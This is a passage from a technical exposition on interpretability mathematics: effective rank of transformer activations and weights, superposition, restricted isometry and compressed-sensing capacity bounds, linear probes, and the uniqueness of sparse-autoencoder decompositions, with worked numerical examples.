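The effective rank is r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it approaches 1 as one singular value becomes much larger than the others. For the singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum in the exponent is 0.94, and the effective rank is about 2.56.

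Other papers use different formulas, and these give very different results for the same four numbers:

| Measure | Value for 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|
| Rank (number of non-zero singular values) | 4 |
| Effective rank | 2.56 |
| Effective rank with squared singular values | 1.33 |
| Participation ratio, (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.12 |
| Stable rank, Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 1.06 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 1 |

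A statement that activations are "low-rank" therefore means little without the formula.

### Measurements of activations

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares the effective rank of the attention output, the MLP output and the running vector, called the residual stream. The measurements use Roy and Vetterli's formula, mostly on 10 million activations for each. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096 (61%), and the residual stream had about 3,600 (88%). Layers 7 and 23 gave similar results.

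The middle layers of other models gave the following effective ranks, as percentages of the number of dimensions:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
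| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

In every row that Wang and colleagues report, attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs. They conclude that attention outputs are also consistently confined to a smaller subspace than residual streams, but in two of the three Qwen3 rows the residual stream has the lower effective rank. The figure of about 90% for residual streams therefore doesn't apply to all models or all kinds of text.

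They trace much of the low effective rank of attention outputs to the output matrix, which shrinks some directions of the combined head outputs. The attention outputs are only approximately confined to a lower-dimensional subspace. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 75% of the singular values of the attention output were more than 1% of the largest, compared with all of them for the residual stream.

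### Anisotropy and very long vectors

Other researchers report far more concentrated activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the single largest direction in Pythia-160M's activations accounted for 5% of the variance at the embedding, 59% after layer 2 and about 93% after layers 3 to 5, but only 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed near 4% or 5% throughout. Activations concentrated along one direction in this way are called anisotropic.

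This seems to contradict the effective rank of 86% that Wang and colleagues found for the same model. Their formula partly explains the difference, because it doesn't square the singular values and so gives small ones more weight. But if one direction holds 93% of the variance, the effective rank by this formula can be at most about 507 of 768, or 66%, even if the rest is spread evenly. The remaining difference probably arises because they excluded activations of extreme length.

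*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a single token can affect these measurements. In the middle layers of many models, the activation of the marker that opens a text becomes thousands of times longer than before. Let M be its squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other activations. The largest squared singular value is the greatest total squared length that the activations have along any one direction. Along the direction of the first activation, this total is at least M, so the largest squared singular value is at least M/(M + R) of the sum of all the squared singular values. In a text of 101 tokens whose first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this fraction is 99.99%, even if the other 100 point in completely different directions.

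In Llama 3 8B, removing the first MLP's contribution to one token kept the normalised entropy of the squared singular values between 0.4 and 0.5 in the middle layers, where it otherwise fell to 0.02. Much of the apparent compression therefore comes from the length of that token's vector and doesn't show that the model has lost distinctions between the other tokens.

*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) interprets a similar fall in entropy as the collapse of token representations into a low-rank subspace, and reports that varying the width across layers avoids this collapse. Supporting that interpretation would require repeating the measurement without the outlier tokens.

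*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the effective rank of the residual stream before and after each module at the most compressed layer of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On average, attention raised the effective rank by 5% and the MLP lowered it by 7%. This is the reverse of their roles in the theory of rank collapse, where attention makes tokens more alike and feed-forward layers counteract this.

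### Measurements of weights

Weight matrices usually have full rank. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the attention matrices of a 12-layer transformer over 30,000 training steps and found that the smallest singular value of every matrix stayed above zero.

The size of the smallest singular value depends partly on the matrix's shape. Most weight matrices start with independent random entries. For a large matrix of this kind with n rows and m columns, where m ≤ n, random matrix theory predicts that the singular values lie between 1 − √(m/n) and 1 + √(m/n), up to a common factor. For the map into the feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted range is 0.47 to 1.53, so the condition number is only about 3.3. For a square matrix, the range starts at zero, so the matrix is nearly singular even before training.

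Training then changes some matrices more than others. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with this prediction. Many singular values of the query matrices were above the predicted range, while those of the attention output matrices stayed close to it. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined eleven GPT-2-style models for different languages and purposes, and found that the singular values of most weight matrices become more concentrated in the last few layers.

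Models can predict text well with less of this spread. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model with a penalty that favours concentrated singular values. The average effective rank of its weight matrices fell by a factor of 2.17, while its loss rose by only 1.1%. Reducing the rank after training affects some matrices more than others. In LLaMA2-7B, *ARA* (2025) found that query and key matrices work with only a few of their singular values, while the value matrices and parts of the feed-forward layer often need all of them.

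High-rank weights can produce low-rank results on a particular text. An attention head multiplies its query and key matrices to score pairs of positions, and the rank of this product is at most the head width. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) compared the product with the scores it gave on 256-token passages from five books. In Mistral-7B, where the head width is 128, the median head needed 66 singular directions to capture 90% of the product's squared size, but only 10 to capture 90% of the scores' squared size. The important directions changed from passage to passage, so a head may use most of its dimensions over a whole corpus but only a few on any one passage.

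Lee conjectures that the cause is the low intrinsic dimension of the activations, but didn't measure intrinsic dimension directly. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set, which may be curved. Low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply low rank. For example, a circle has intrinsic dimension 1, but it spans a plane, so a matrix of points on it has rank 2. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) also describes attention outputs as lying on a low-dimensional curved surface, but its evidence is the low stable rank of queries, keys and values in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Stable rank can be close to 1 even when many directions are active, as *Spectral Weight Decay* points out.

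### Can low-variance directions carry important content?

Directions in the residual stream that carry little variance can still matter for a model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the directions with the most variance in the middle blocks of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The unmodified model scored 47. Keeping 256 of the 768 directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity to 145. Keeping 8 preserved about 95% and raised perplexity to 3,441.

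*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-2, though it is a preprint by a single author at a company. Keeping only the 32 largest directions raised perplexity from 29 to 269, and changing the activation along the eight largest affected the output about one-fifth as much as changing it along random directions.

A few tokens with very long vectors may exaggerate these results. If they account for most of the total variance, 0.1% of the total could be a much larger share of the variance among ordinary tokens. Wang and colleagues excluded the most extreme activations and still needed 97% of the directions in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B to recover 99% of the performance lost by setting the activation to zero. For the attention output, they needed 39%.

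A direction that barely affects average performance can still carry a concept, because variance depends on how often the concept occurs. A concept with strength s in a fraction q of tokens, and 0 elsewhere, has variance q(1 − q)s². If it has strength 10 in one token out of 10,000, its variance is about 0.01. A concept whose strength varies across all tokens with a standard deviation of 1 has a hundred times that variance, although the rare concept changes the activation far more when it is present.

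Probes can find concepts in directions with little variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined directions that separate true statements from false ones. In five of nine tasks, the direction accounted for about 1% of the variance or less, though this is well above the average for one direction among thousands. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a linear probe could tell whether a model had learned something earlier or later in training, even though the two groups overlapped completely along the two directions with the most variance.

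Small singular values can matter in weight matrices too. Staats and colleagues removed the singular values of Pythia's weight matrices one tenth at a time. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning barely changed its final accuracy, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop.

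## Can a layer hold more concepts than it has dimensions?

If a model uses more concepts (m) than a layer has dimensions (d), A maps some different lists of strengths to the same vector. But most lists never occur. For example, a text about a cat in Paris is unlikely to also be about tax law, chess and volcanoes. If each text contains only a few of the m concepts, A only has to map the lists with few non-zero entries to different vectors, and it can do this even when m is far larger than d. Researchers call this superposition.

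A list is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) postulates that activations are sums of a few concept vectors, each with a non-negative strength. Whether this holds for trained networks is an empirical question.

### When sparse lists stay distinct

A sends different k-sparse lists to different activations exactly when every set of 2k columns of A is independent.

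To prove this, suppose the columns meet this condition and two k-sparse lists z and z′ have the same activation. Then A(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, A(z − z′) is a combination of at most 2k columns. Those columns are independent, so every weight in the combination is zero and z = z′.

Conversely, suppose some 2k columns are dependent. Then some non-zero list c has at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfies Ac = 0. We split these entries between z and z′, with at most k in each, and reverse the signs of those in z′. Both lists are k-sparse and z − z′ = c, so they differ but have the same activation. Candès and Tao split a dependency in the same way in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005) and note that dependencies among a large number of columns do not cause this problem.

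The toy matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) meets the condition for k = 1, because no two of its columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are multiples of each other. Texts with different single concepts therefore have different activations. For k = 2, the condition covers sets of four columns, but the matrix has only three, so all three would have to be independent. They are not, because the first two add up to the third, so a text with cat and night has the same activation as a happy text.

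At most d vectors in d dimensions can be independent, so d must be at least 2k. Having 2k dimensions is also enough, however many concepts there are. For k = 1 and d = 2, we can use any number of vectors in a plane as long as no two lie on the same line through the origin. For larger k, we can give each concept its own number t and the column (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)). Any d of these columns are independent, because otherwise some non-zero polynomial of degree at most d − 1 would have d roots, which is impossible. By this count, 20 dimensions can hold a million concepts with ten active at a time.

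The count is misleading because it ignores noise. If a million concepts are lines through one point of a plane, at least two of the lines are less than 0.0002 degrees apart, so a tiny disturbance is enough to turn one concept into another.

### The restricted isometry property

With noise, different sparse lists need activations that are some distance apart. The restricted isometry constant of A for s-sparse lists is the smallest number δₛ such that

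(1 − δₛ)|z|² ≤ |Az|² ≤ (1 + δₛ)|z|²

for every s-sparse z. A matrix has the restricted isometry property if this constant is small, which means that the matrix nearly preserves the length of every sparse list.

The difference between two k-sparse lists is 2k-sparse, so their activations are at least √(1 − δ₂ₖ) times as far apart as the lists themselves. If δ₂ₖ is less than 1, all k-sparse lists therefore stay distinct, with a margin for noise. The property is equivalent to requiring that the singular values of every set of 2k columns lie between √(1 − δ₂ₖ) and √(1 + δ₂ₖ). If δ₂ₖ = 0.5, the condition number of each such set is at most √3, or about 1.7, even though the whole matrix has a large kernel.

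### Recovering a sparse list

Even when sparse lists stay distinct, we need a way to find the right one. In the toy case, the lists (t, t, 1 − t) all produce the activation (1, 1). The pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), in which all three concepts are active. Basis pursuit instead gives the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Here that sum is 2|t| + |1 − t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit gives (0, 0, 1). This is right for a happy text but wrong for one with cat and night.

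The study of such methods is called compressed sensing. In the 2000s, Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse list exactly if the matrix is suitable and d is some constant multiple of k log(m/k). Random matrices are suitable with high probability. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that recovery also tolerates noise if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41. No method that tolerates noise can reduce d by more than a constant factor.

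A counting argument like the one in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains where the logarithm comes from. Suppose noise lets us distinguish only 16 levels of each number in the activation. Then d numbers have at most 16^d distinguishable combinations. There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten concepts from a million, so d must be at least 45, even if we only want to know which concepts are active. In general, there are at least (m/k)^k ways to choose k concepts from m, and the logarithm of (m/k)^k is k log(m/k).

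Basis pursuit is nonlinear. It requires knowing A and solving a new optimisation problem for each activation, which is much more than one neuron in the next layer can do.

### Three concepts in a plane

The simplest nonlinear step that a network can take is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Shi and colleagues show what it achieves with three concept vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to each other:

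a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −1/2. If we use each representation vector as its own probe, a text with only the first concept, at strength 2, gives the readings 2, −1 and −1. The two negative readings are interference, because the first concept affects the probes for the other two. A ReLU sets them to zero and leaves the correct strengths (2, 0, 0). This works for any single concept at any positive strength.

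No set of linear probes can match this. The three vectors add up to zero, so any probe's readings on them also add up to zero. The probe for the first concept should give 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, so at least one of its readings must be off by 1/3 or more.

With two active concepts, the ReLU no longer gives exact strengths. Strengths of (1, 1, 0) produce the readings 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU finds the right concepts at half their strength. Strengths of (3, 1, 0) produce 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so the ReLU misses the weaker concept. The activation still determines the strengths in both cases. Because strengths are never negative, two different lists with at most k active concepts each can give the same activation only if the kernel contains a non-zero list with at most k positive and at most k negative entries. Here the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so different lists with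 up to two active concepts always give different activations. If all three concepts are equally strong, the activation is zero, and no decoder can distinguish the text from one with no active concepts.

### Toy models of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training leads networks to such arrangements. They generated artificial lists of strengths in which each entry was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Their network compressed each list z to an activation h = Az with fewer entries, then approximated z as ReLU(Aᵀh + bias). Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on some concepts than others. For comparison, they trained a linear version without the ReLU.

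With 20 concepts and 5 dimensions, the linear version always kept the five most important concepts, each in its own perpendicular direction, and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when all concepts were active most of the time. As concepts became sparser, it stored more of them, beginning with the less important ones, and at first arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A smaller model with five concepts and two dimensions stored two concepts when they were dense, four when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five, as a regular pentagon, at 90%.

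The linear version gains nothing from overlap because its rank is limited. Its readings are BᵀAz, where BᵀA is an m × m matrix with rank at most d. As Shi and colleagues explain, the total squared difference between the identity matrix and any matrix of rank d is at least m − d. If the concept strengths are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the expected squared error is therefore at least (m − d)σ². Dropping m − d concepts and always guessing their average strength gives exactly this error.

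The ReLU makes some interference harmless. When only concept i is active, at strength 1, its effect on concept j adds (aᵢ·aⱼ)² to the linear model's error, multiplied by the importance of j. In the ReLU model, ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ + bias)² replaces (aᵢ·aⱼ)², and it is zero if the dot product is negative and the bias is zero. A negative bias can also cancel small positive dot products, but it lowers the readings of active concepts too. As concepts become sparser, a larger share of the inputs with any active concepts have exactly one, and the network gains more from storing extra concepts.

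An example with two concepts and one dimension shows the size of this gain. Suppose each concept has strength 1 with probability p, independently of the other, and 0 otherwise. A network can store one concept and always output 0 for the other, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, so that h = z₁ − z₂, and read them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These readings are wrong only when both concepts are active, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2. For p = 0.01, it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Shi and colleagues also calculate that the best linear reading of h explains only half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are.

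Elhage and colleagues found sharp boundaries of this kind in training. As they varied sparsity and importance, an extra concept switched abruptly between being absent, sharing a dimension and having a dimension to itself. They also found triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. We can measure how much of a dimension each concept gets by

|aᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)²,

where the sum includes i itself. This is 1/2 for a concept in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon, and the total over all concepts is never more than the rank of A.

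The toy networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but their concepts are artificial, independent and known in advance. Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear which findings apply to real networks, and they suspect that the neat shapes are partly an artifact of their setup. Shi and colleagues report that correlated concepts can produce clusters and cycles instead.

Finding a neuron that responds to several concepts does not show that a real network uses superposition. For example, if two concepts have the representation vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, but the vectors are perpendicular, so two linear probes can separate them exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as overlapping representation vectors from which a single decoder can read every concept to within a stated error.

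### How many dimensions linear probes need

Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be for every concept to be linearly accessible, with an error below ε, on all k-sparse lists with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that d of order k² log m is enough and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Nonlinear decoding needs only d of order k log(m/k), so linear accessibility is a much stronger requirement than linear representation when many concepts are active at once. But m appears only inside a logarithm in all these bounds, so for a fixed k the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

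To prove that order k² log m is enough, they use each representation vector as its own probe. If all the vectors have length 1 and every dot product between two of them is smaller than μ in size, the reading of concept i is

aᵢ·h = zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active concepts. There are at most k of these, so the error is less than kμ, and μ = ε/k keeps it below ε.

Random vectors have dot products this small if d is large enough. Let every entry of A be 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The dot product of two columns is then the average of d random signs. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it reaches μ in size is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of columns, so the probability that any pair fails is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). This is no more than δ if

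d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

A suitable matrix exists if the failure probability δ is below 1. Suppose we want a million concepts, an error below 0.5, which is enough to separate strength 0 from strength 1, and δ of at most 0.5. If k = 10 concepts are active, μ must be 0.05, and applying the formula gives d ≈ 22,700. With the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the formula guarantees a suitable matrix only up to k = 4. The number of active concepts matters much more than the total. With ten active, a trillion concepts would need about 44,800 dimensions, less than twice as many as a million concepts would need. A million concepts with 20 active would need about 90,600.

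These figures show what is sufficient. A better arrangement than random vectors might need fewer dimensions, though the lower bound limits the possible improvement.

### Why a low-rank matrix can't be close to the identity

Perfect probes would make BᵀA the identity matrix, which has rank m, but the rank of BᵀA is at most d. The lower bound depends on how close to the identity a matrix of rank d can be.

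Suppose the diagonal entries are all 1 and the others are at most μ in size. The diagonal adds up to m, and this sum is never more than the sum of the singular values. At most d singular values are non-zero, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their sum is at most √d times the square root of the sum of their squares. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Together, these facts give

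d ≥ m / (1 + (m − 1)μ²).

With μ = 0, the inequality requires d ≥ m. With a million concepts and μ = 0.05, it requires at least 400 dimensions. When m is very large, the right-hand side is close to 1/μ². Substituting μ = ε/k gives k²/ε², which is already quadratic in k. Garg and colleagues use a stronger theorem by Noga Alon, which gives a rank of at least order log m / (μ² log(1/μ)).

This doesn't finish the proof, because one large entry outside the diagonal may be harmless. An interference slightly above ε/k causes an error above ε only if k such interferences affect the same probe and add up. The rest of the proof shows that this must happen somewhere if d is too small:

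1. Apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) concepts, using only their rows and columns of BᵀA. If d is too small, each group contains a pair in which one concept interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each concept and a line between every two that interfere in this way. No group of m/(4k + 1) points is free of lines, and Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that the graph has many lines in total.
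3. Each line stands for at least one large entry of BᵀA. Sharing these entries among the m rows leaves some row with at least 2k of them.
4. At least k of the entries in that row have the same sign. In a text with exactly those k concepts at full strength, the probe for the row gives a reading above ε in size, although its own concept is absent.

The proof requires ε to be larger than k^(3/2)√5/√m, which is about 0.07 when k = 10 concepts are active out of m = 1,000,000. The proof holds for any choice of A and B, including probes that differ from the representation vectors.

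### What the next layer can use

A neuron in the next layer also adds a bias to the dot product and applies a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues prove that these additions do not lower the order of d. They consider concepts that are either present or absent, and require only that the neuron's output be positive when the concept is present and not otherwise. If the nonlinear function never decreases, a larger output means a larger dot product, so a threshold on the dot product would separate the two cases equally well. They then show that separating the cases by thresholds still requires d of the same order when k is below √m.

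This is compatible with the ReLU's success in the triangle. When one concept is active there, its linear reading is positive and the others are negative, so a threshold at zero identifies it. The ReLU makes the strength readings more accurate by removing the errors of −1/2, but it doesn't identify any concept that a threshold would miss. Several layers in sequence may do better, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run iterative sparse recovery methods.

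The number of neurons in the next layer is also a limit. Garg and colleagues point out that n neurons amount to n probes, so they can't read exponentially many concepts separately. Computing new concepts is even harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about fixed-depth networks that compute many logical functions at once. On the order of log m dimensions are enough to store m results, but under Adler and Shavit's assumptions, a network of width n can compute at most on the order of n²/log n of them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes an explicit construction that simulates logical circuits of width about d^1.5 in d dimensions by alternating layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct the accumulated errors.

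### Representation and probe vectors can be nearly perpendicular

Accurate reading requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other concepts. It doesn't require the representation vectors to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues show how far apart these two conditions can be, and a simplified version of their construction needs only four dimensions for two concepts:

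- representation vectors: (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0)
- probe vectors: (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 3).

Each probe gives 1 on its own concept and 0 on the other. The two representation vectors are only about 26 degrees apart, and so are the two probes, while each concept's probe is about 84 degrees from its representation vector. The large third entry makes the representation vectors similar, and the large fourth entry makes the probes similar. Neither affects the probes' outputs, because the probes are 0 in the third entry and the representation vectors are 0 in the fourth. The same two extra dimensions work for any number of concepts. Replacing 3 with a large enough number brings the 26-degree angles as close to 0, and the 84-degree angles as close to 90, as we like.

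This matters for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned vectors. They learn one vector to detect each concept and another to add it back, and the two often differ. A concept can have one direction for each role, though Garg and colleagues mention some confusion about which is the "true" one.

Limits on the vectors' lengths rule out the extreme cases. If a probe reads its own concept with error below ε, then aᵢ·bᵢ > 1 − ε. If no vector is longer than γ, the cosine of the angle between aᵢ and bᵢ is then at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the example, γ² is 10 and the error is zero, so the cosine must be at least 0.1, and it is exactly 0.1. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cosine between a probe and its representation vector must be at least 0.9, and Garg and colleagues' bound limits the cosine between two different representation vectors to about 0.55. As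 ε approaches zero with γ = 1, each probe aligns with its representation vector, and the vectors for different concepts become perpendicular.

### Typical texts and worst cases

The bounds of order k² cover every combination of k concepts, including those where all the interference adds up. In most combinations, the interference largely cancels. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so k active concepts of strength 1 interfere with another concept's reading by about √(k/d). With k = 10 and d = 4,096, this is about 0.05. The largest error among a million readings would typically be about five times that, or 0.25.

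Vompa turns this into a guarantee for any set of k concepts that we fix before drawing the random vectors. With no other noise, all readings have errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This grows with k rather than k². In simulations with up to 4,096 concepts and 512 dimensions, a closely related approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. The following table, calculated from the two formulas, gives numbers of dimensions that are enough for a million concepts and an error below 0.5. The last column allows a failure probability of 0.001, so on average at most one set in a thousand fails.

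| Active concepts | Every set of concepts | A typical set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,600 | 700 |
| 10 | 22,700 | 1,700 |
| 30 | 204,000 | 5,100 |
| 100 | 2,270,000 | 17,100 |

The guarantee for every set is useless in the bottom row, because a million dimensions would be enough to give each concept its own. For typical sets, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 23 active concepts, compared with 4 if the guarantee must hold for every set.

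How training arranges the concepts determines which column is closer to a real model, and neither formula describes this arrangement. Vompa calls the link between these results and language models speculative, partly because trained networks needn't use random directions. A network can give opposite directions to concepts that rarely occur together, as the toy models did, and similar directions to concepts such as "Christmas" and "December", where the interference usually helps. Errors would then be small on familiar texts and larger on unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July". Someone trying to mislead a probe can also search for text that combines concepts whose interference adds up, and only the stricter guarantee holds against them.

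## Do real activations decompose into a sparse sum of concept vectors?

The capacity results assume that an activation is a sum of a few concept vectors, h = Az. We can observe only h in a trained network, so to test this assumption we have to estimate A and z together.

There is some direct evidence that concepts add. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) compared an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the separate pictures was close to the activation for the combined picture. This effect was statistically significant over ten sets of pictures, and adding the raw pixels did not produce it. But we can't tell from this which vectors are the basic ones. The elephant's vector may itself be a sum of vectors for "grey", "animal" and "trunk", or for concepts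 that have no name.

### How a sparse autoencoder estimates A and z

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation h and tries to output the same activation. It computes

ẑ = σ(B̂ᵀh + b)

ĥ = Âẑ + c.

The columns of Â are the estimated representation vectors, and ẑ lists their estimated strengths. The columns of B̂ act as probes, and b and c are constant vectors. The function σ is nonlinear and sets most entries to zero. In the TopK version, it keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. In an older version, σ is a ReLU, and a penalty on the sum of the strengths keeps most of them at zero. Training adjusts Â, B̂, b and c to make |h − ĥ|² small over many activations. Nobody labels the texts, but the researcher chooses the number of columns in Â and how strongly to enforce sparsity.

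Researchers call each column of Â, together with its entry in ẑ, a feature of the autoencoder. It is an open question whether these features match the concepts the network itself uses.

An autoencoder can reconstruct h imperfectly even if h = Az holds exactly and the autoencoder has found the right vectors. The three concept vectors at 120 degrees from the previous section are an example. When two of those concepts were equally strong, the ReLU gave each half its true strength. An autoencoder that used these vectors as both Â and B̂ would therefore output only half of h, and its squared error would be a quarter of the squared length of h.

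The idea predates its use on language models. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Faruqui and colleagues converted word vectors into sparse vectors and asked people to spot the odd word out among words that scored highly on the same entry. People succeeded 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. Sparse vectors are easier for people to understand, but that doesn't show that a network computes with them.

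### What the reconstruction leaves out

Reconstruction is usually measured by explained variance, 1 − mean(|h − ĥ|²) / mean(|h − h̄|²), where ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h and h̄ is the average activation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens. A TopK autoencoder explained 86.2% of the variance with 32 features active at a time and 90.2% with 80, so two and a half times as many active features reduced the unexplained share only from 13.8% to 9.8%.

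The gap may arise because the list of features is too short, because training stopped at a poor solution, or because the single nonlinear step estimates the strengths badly, as in the example with three vectors. It may also arise because part of the activation isn't a sparse sum at all. Explained variance alone can't distinguish these causes.

The share of variance explained also doesn't show how much the missing part matters. When Salfati removed only about 0.1% of the variance in GPT-2's middle blocks, the model's perplexity tripled, although a few very long vectors may account for much of the variance in that test.

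### When is the decomposition unique?

Without further conditions, many pairs of A and z satisfy h = Az. For any invertible m × m matrix M, we can replace A by AM and z by M⁻¹z without changing h. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹z usually has many non-zero entries.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg work out when sparsity leaves only one solution. They postulate that h = Az holds exactly for every text, with the same matrix A, and call the columns of A atoms. Each atom has length 1, and each text has at most k active atoms, with non-negative strengths. The matrix must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property: for some fixed γ > 0, |Av| ≥ γ|v| for every list v with at most 2k non-zero entries.

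The uniqueness theorem also requires that, for every set of k atoms, some texts activate exactly those atoms. Across those texts, the atoms' strengths must vary enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. For example, if "cat" and "happy" always had equal strengths when they occurred together, their joint strengths would lie on one line, and a single vector could replace the pair.

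Now suppose that another dictionary, A′ with m′ columns and at most k′ active at once, produces exactly the same activations and meets the same isometry condition for its own k′. The theorem then says:

- k′ can't be smaller than k.
- If m′ = m and k′ = k, the two dictionaries are the same except for the order of their columns.
- If m′ is smaller than m, k′ must be at least 2k.

The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use at least k active vectors.

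The proof starts with any set of k atoms. Each activation they produce lies in the span of some k′ columns of A′, and there are only finitely many ways to choose those columns. If every choice covered only a lower-dimensional part of the possible strengths, finitely many such parts would cover all the strengths that occur, and the texts would not be rich. So some k′ columns of A′ must span every activation the k atoms can produce. Since the atoms are independent, k′ is at least k.

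When the two dictionaries have the same size and sparsity, these spans coincide. If two sets of atoms share only "cat", their spans meet in the line through the cat vector. The corresponding spans from A′ meet in the same line, which must contain one column of A′. Because the columns have length 1 and the strengths are never negative, that column is the cat vector. For smaller dictionaries, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg link each atom to the columns of A′ needed to write it. If k′ is less than 2k, every group of atoms needs at least as many columns as it has members. Hall's theorem, a result about pairing up two sets, then implies that each atom can be paired with a different column, so m′ is at least m.

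Real texts can't meet the richness condition exactly. A language model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many texts. Each text gives one list of strengths, which lies on a line through zero, so all the lists fit on finitely many lines. The condition rules this out when k is 2 or more. It also requires every combination of k atoms to occur, and there are far more combinations than any collection of texts could cover. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, which may still be a good approximation if the strengths vary widely enough.

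It also doesn't prove that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, especially since different autoencoders often learn different features.

### What should a small autoencoder find?

Nobody knows how many atoms a network would have, and most autoencoders are probably too small to hold them all. Peng and colleagues argue that a small autoencoder should still find the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the n most common. Their recovery principle says that an autoencoder with n features recovers atom i if

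pᵢ ≥ C · T(n),

where the constant C doesn't depend on n or on the total number of atoms. To recover an atom means to have a feature that points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same texts.

In the paper's example, trees and pavements usually occur together, so one combined vector saves space in the dictionary. But a text with a tree and no pavement then needs the combined vector and another to cancel the pavement. Separate vectors for the two are more flexible and use no more active features for such a text.

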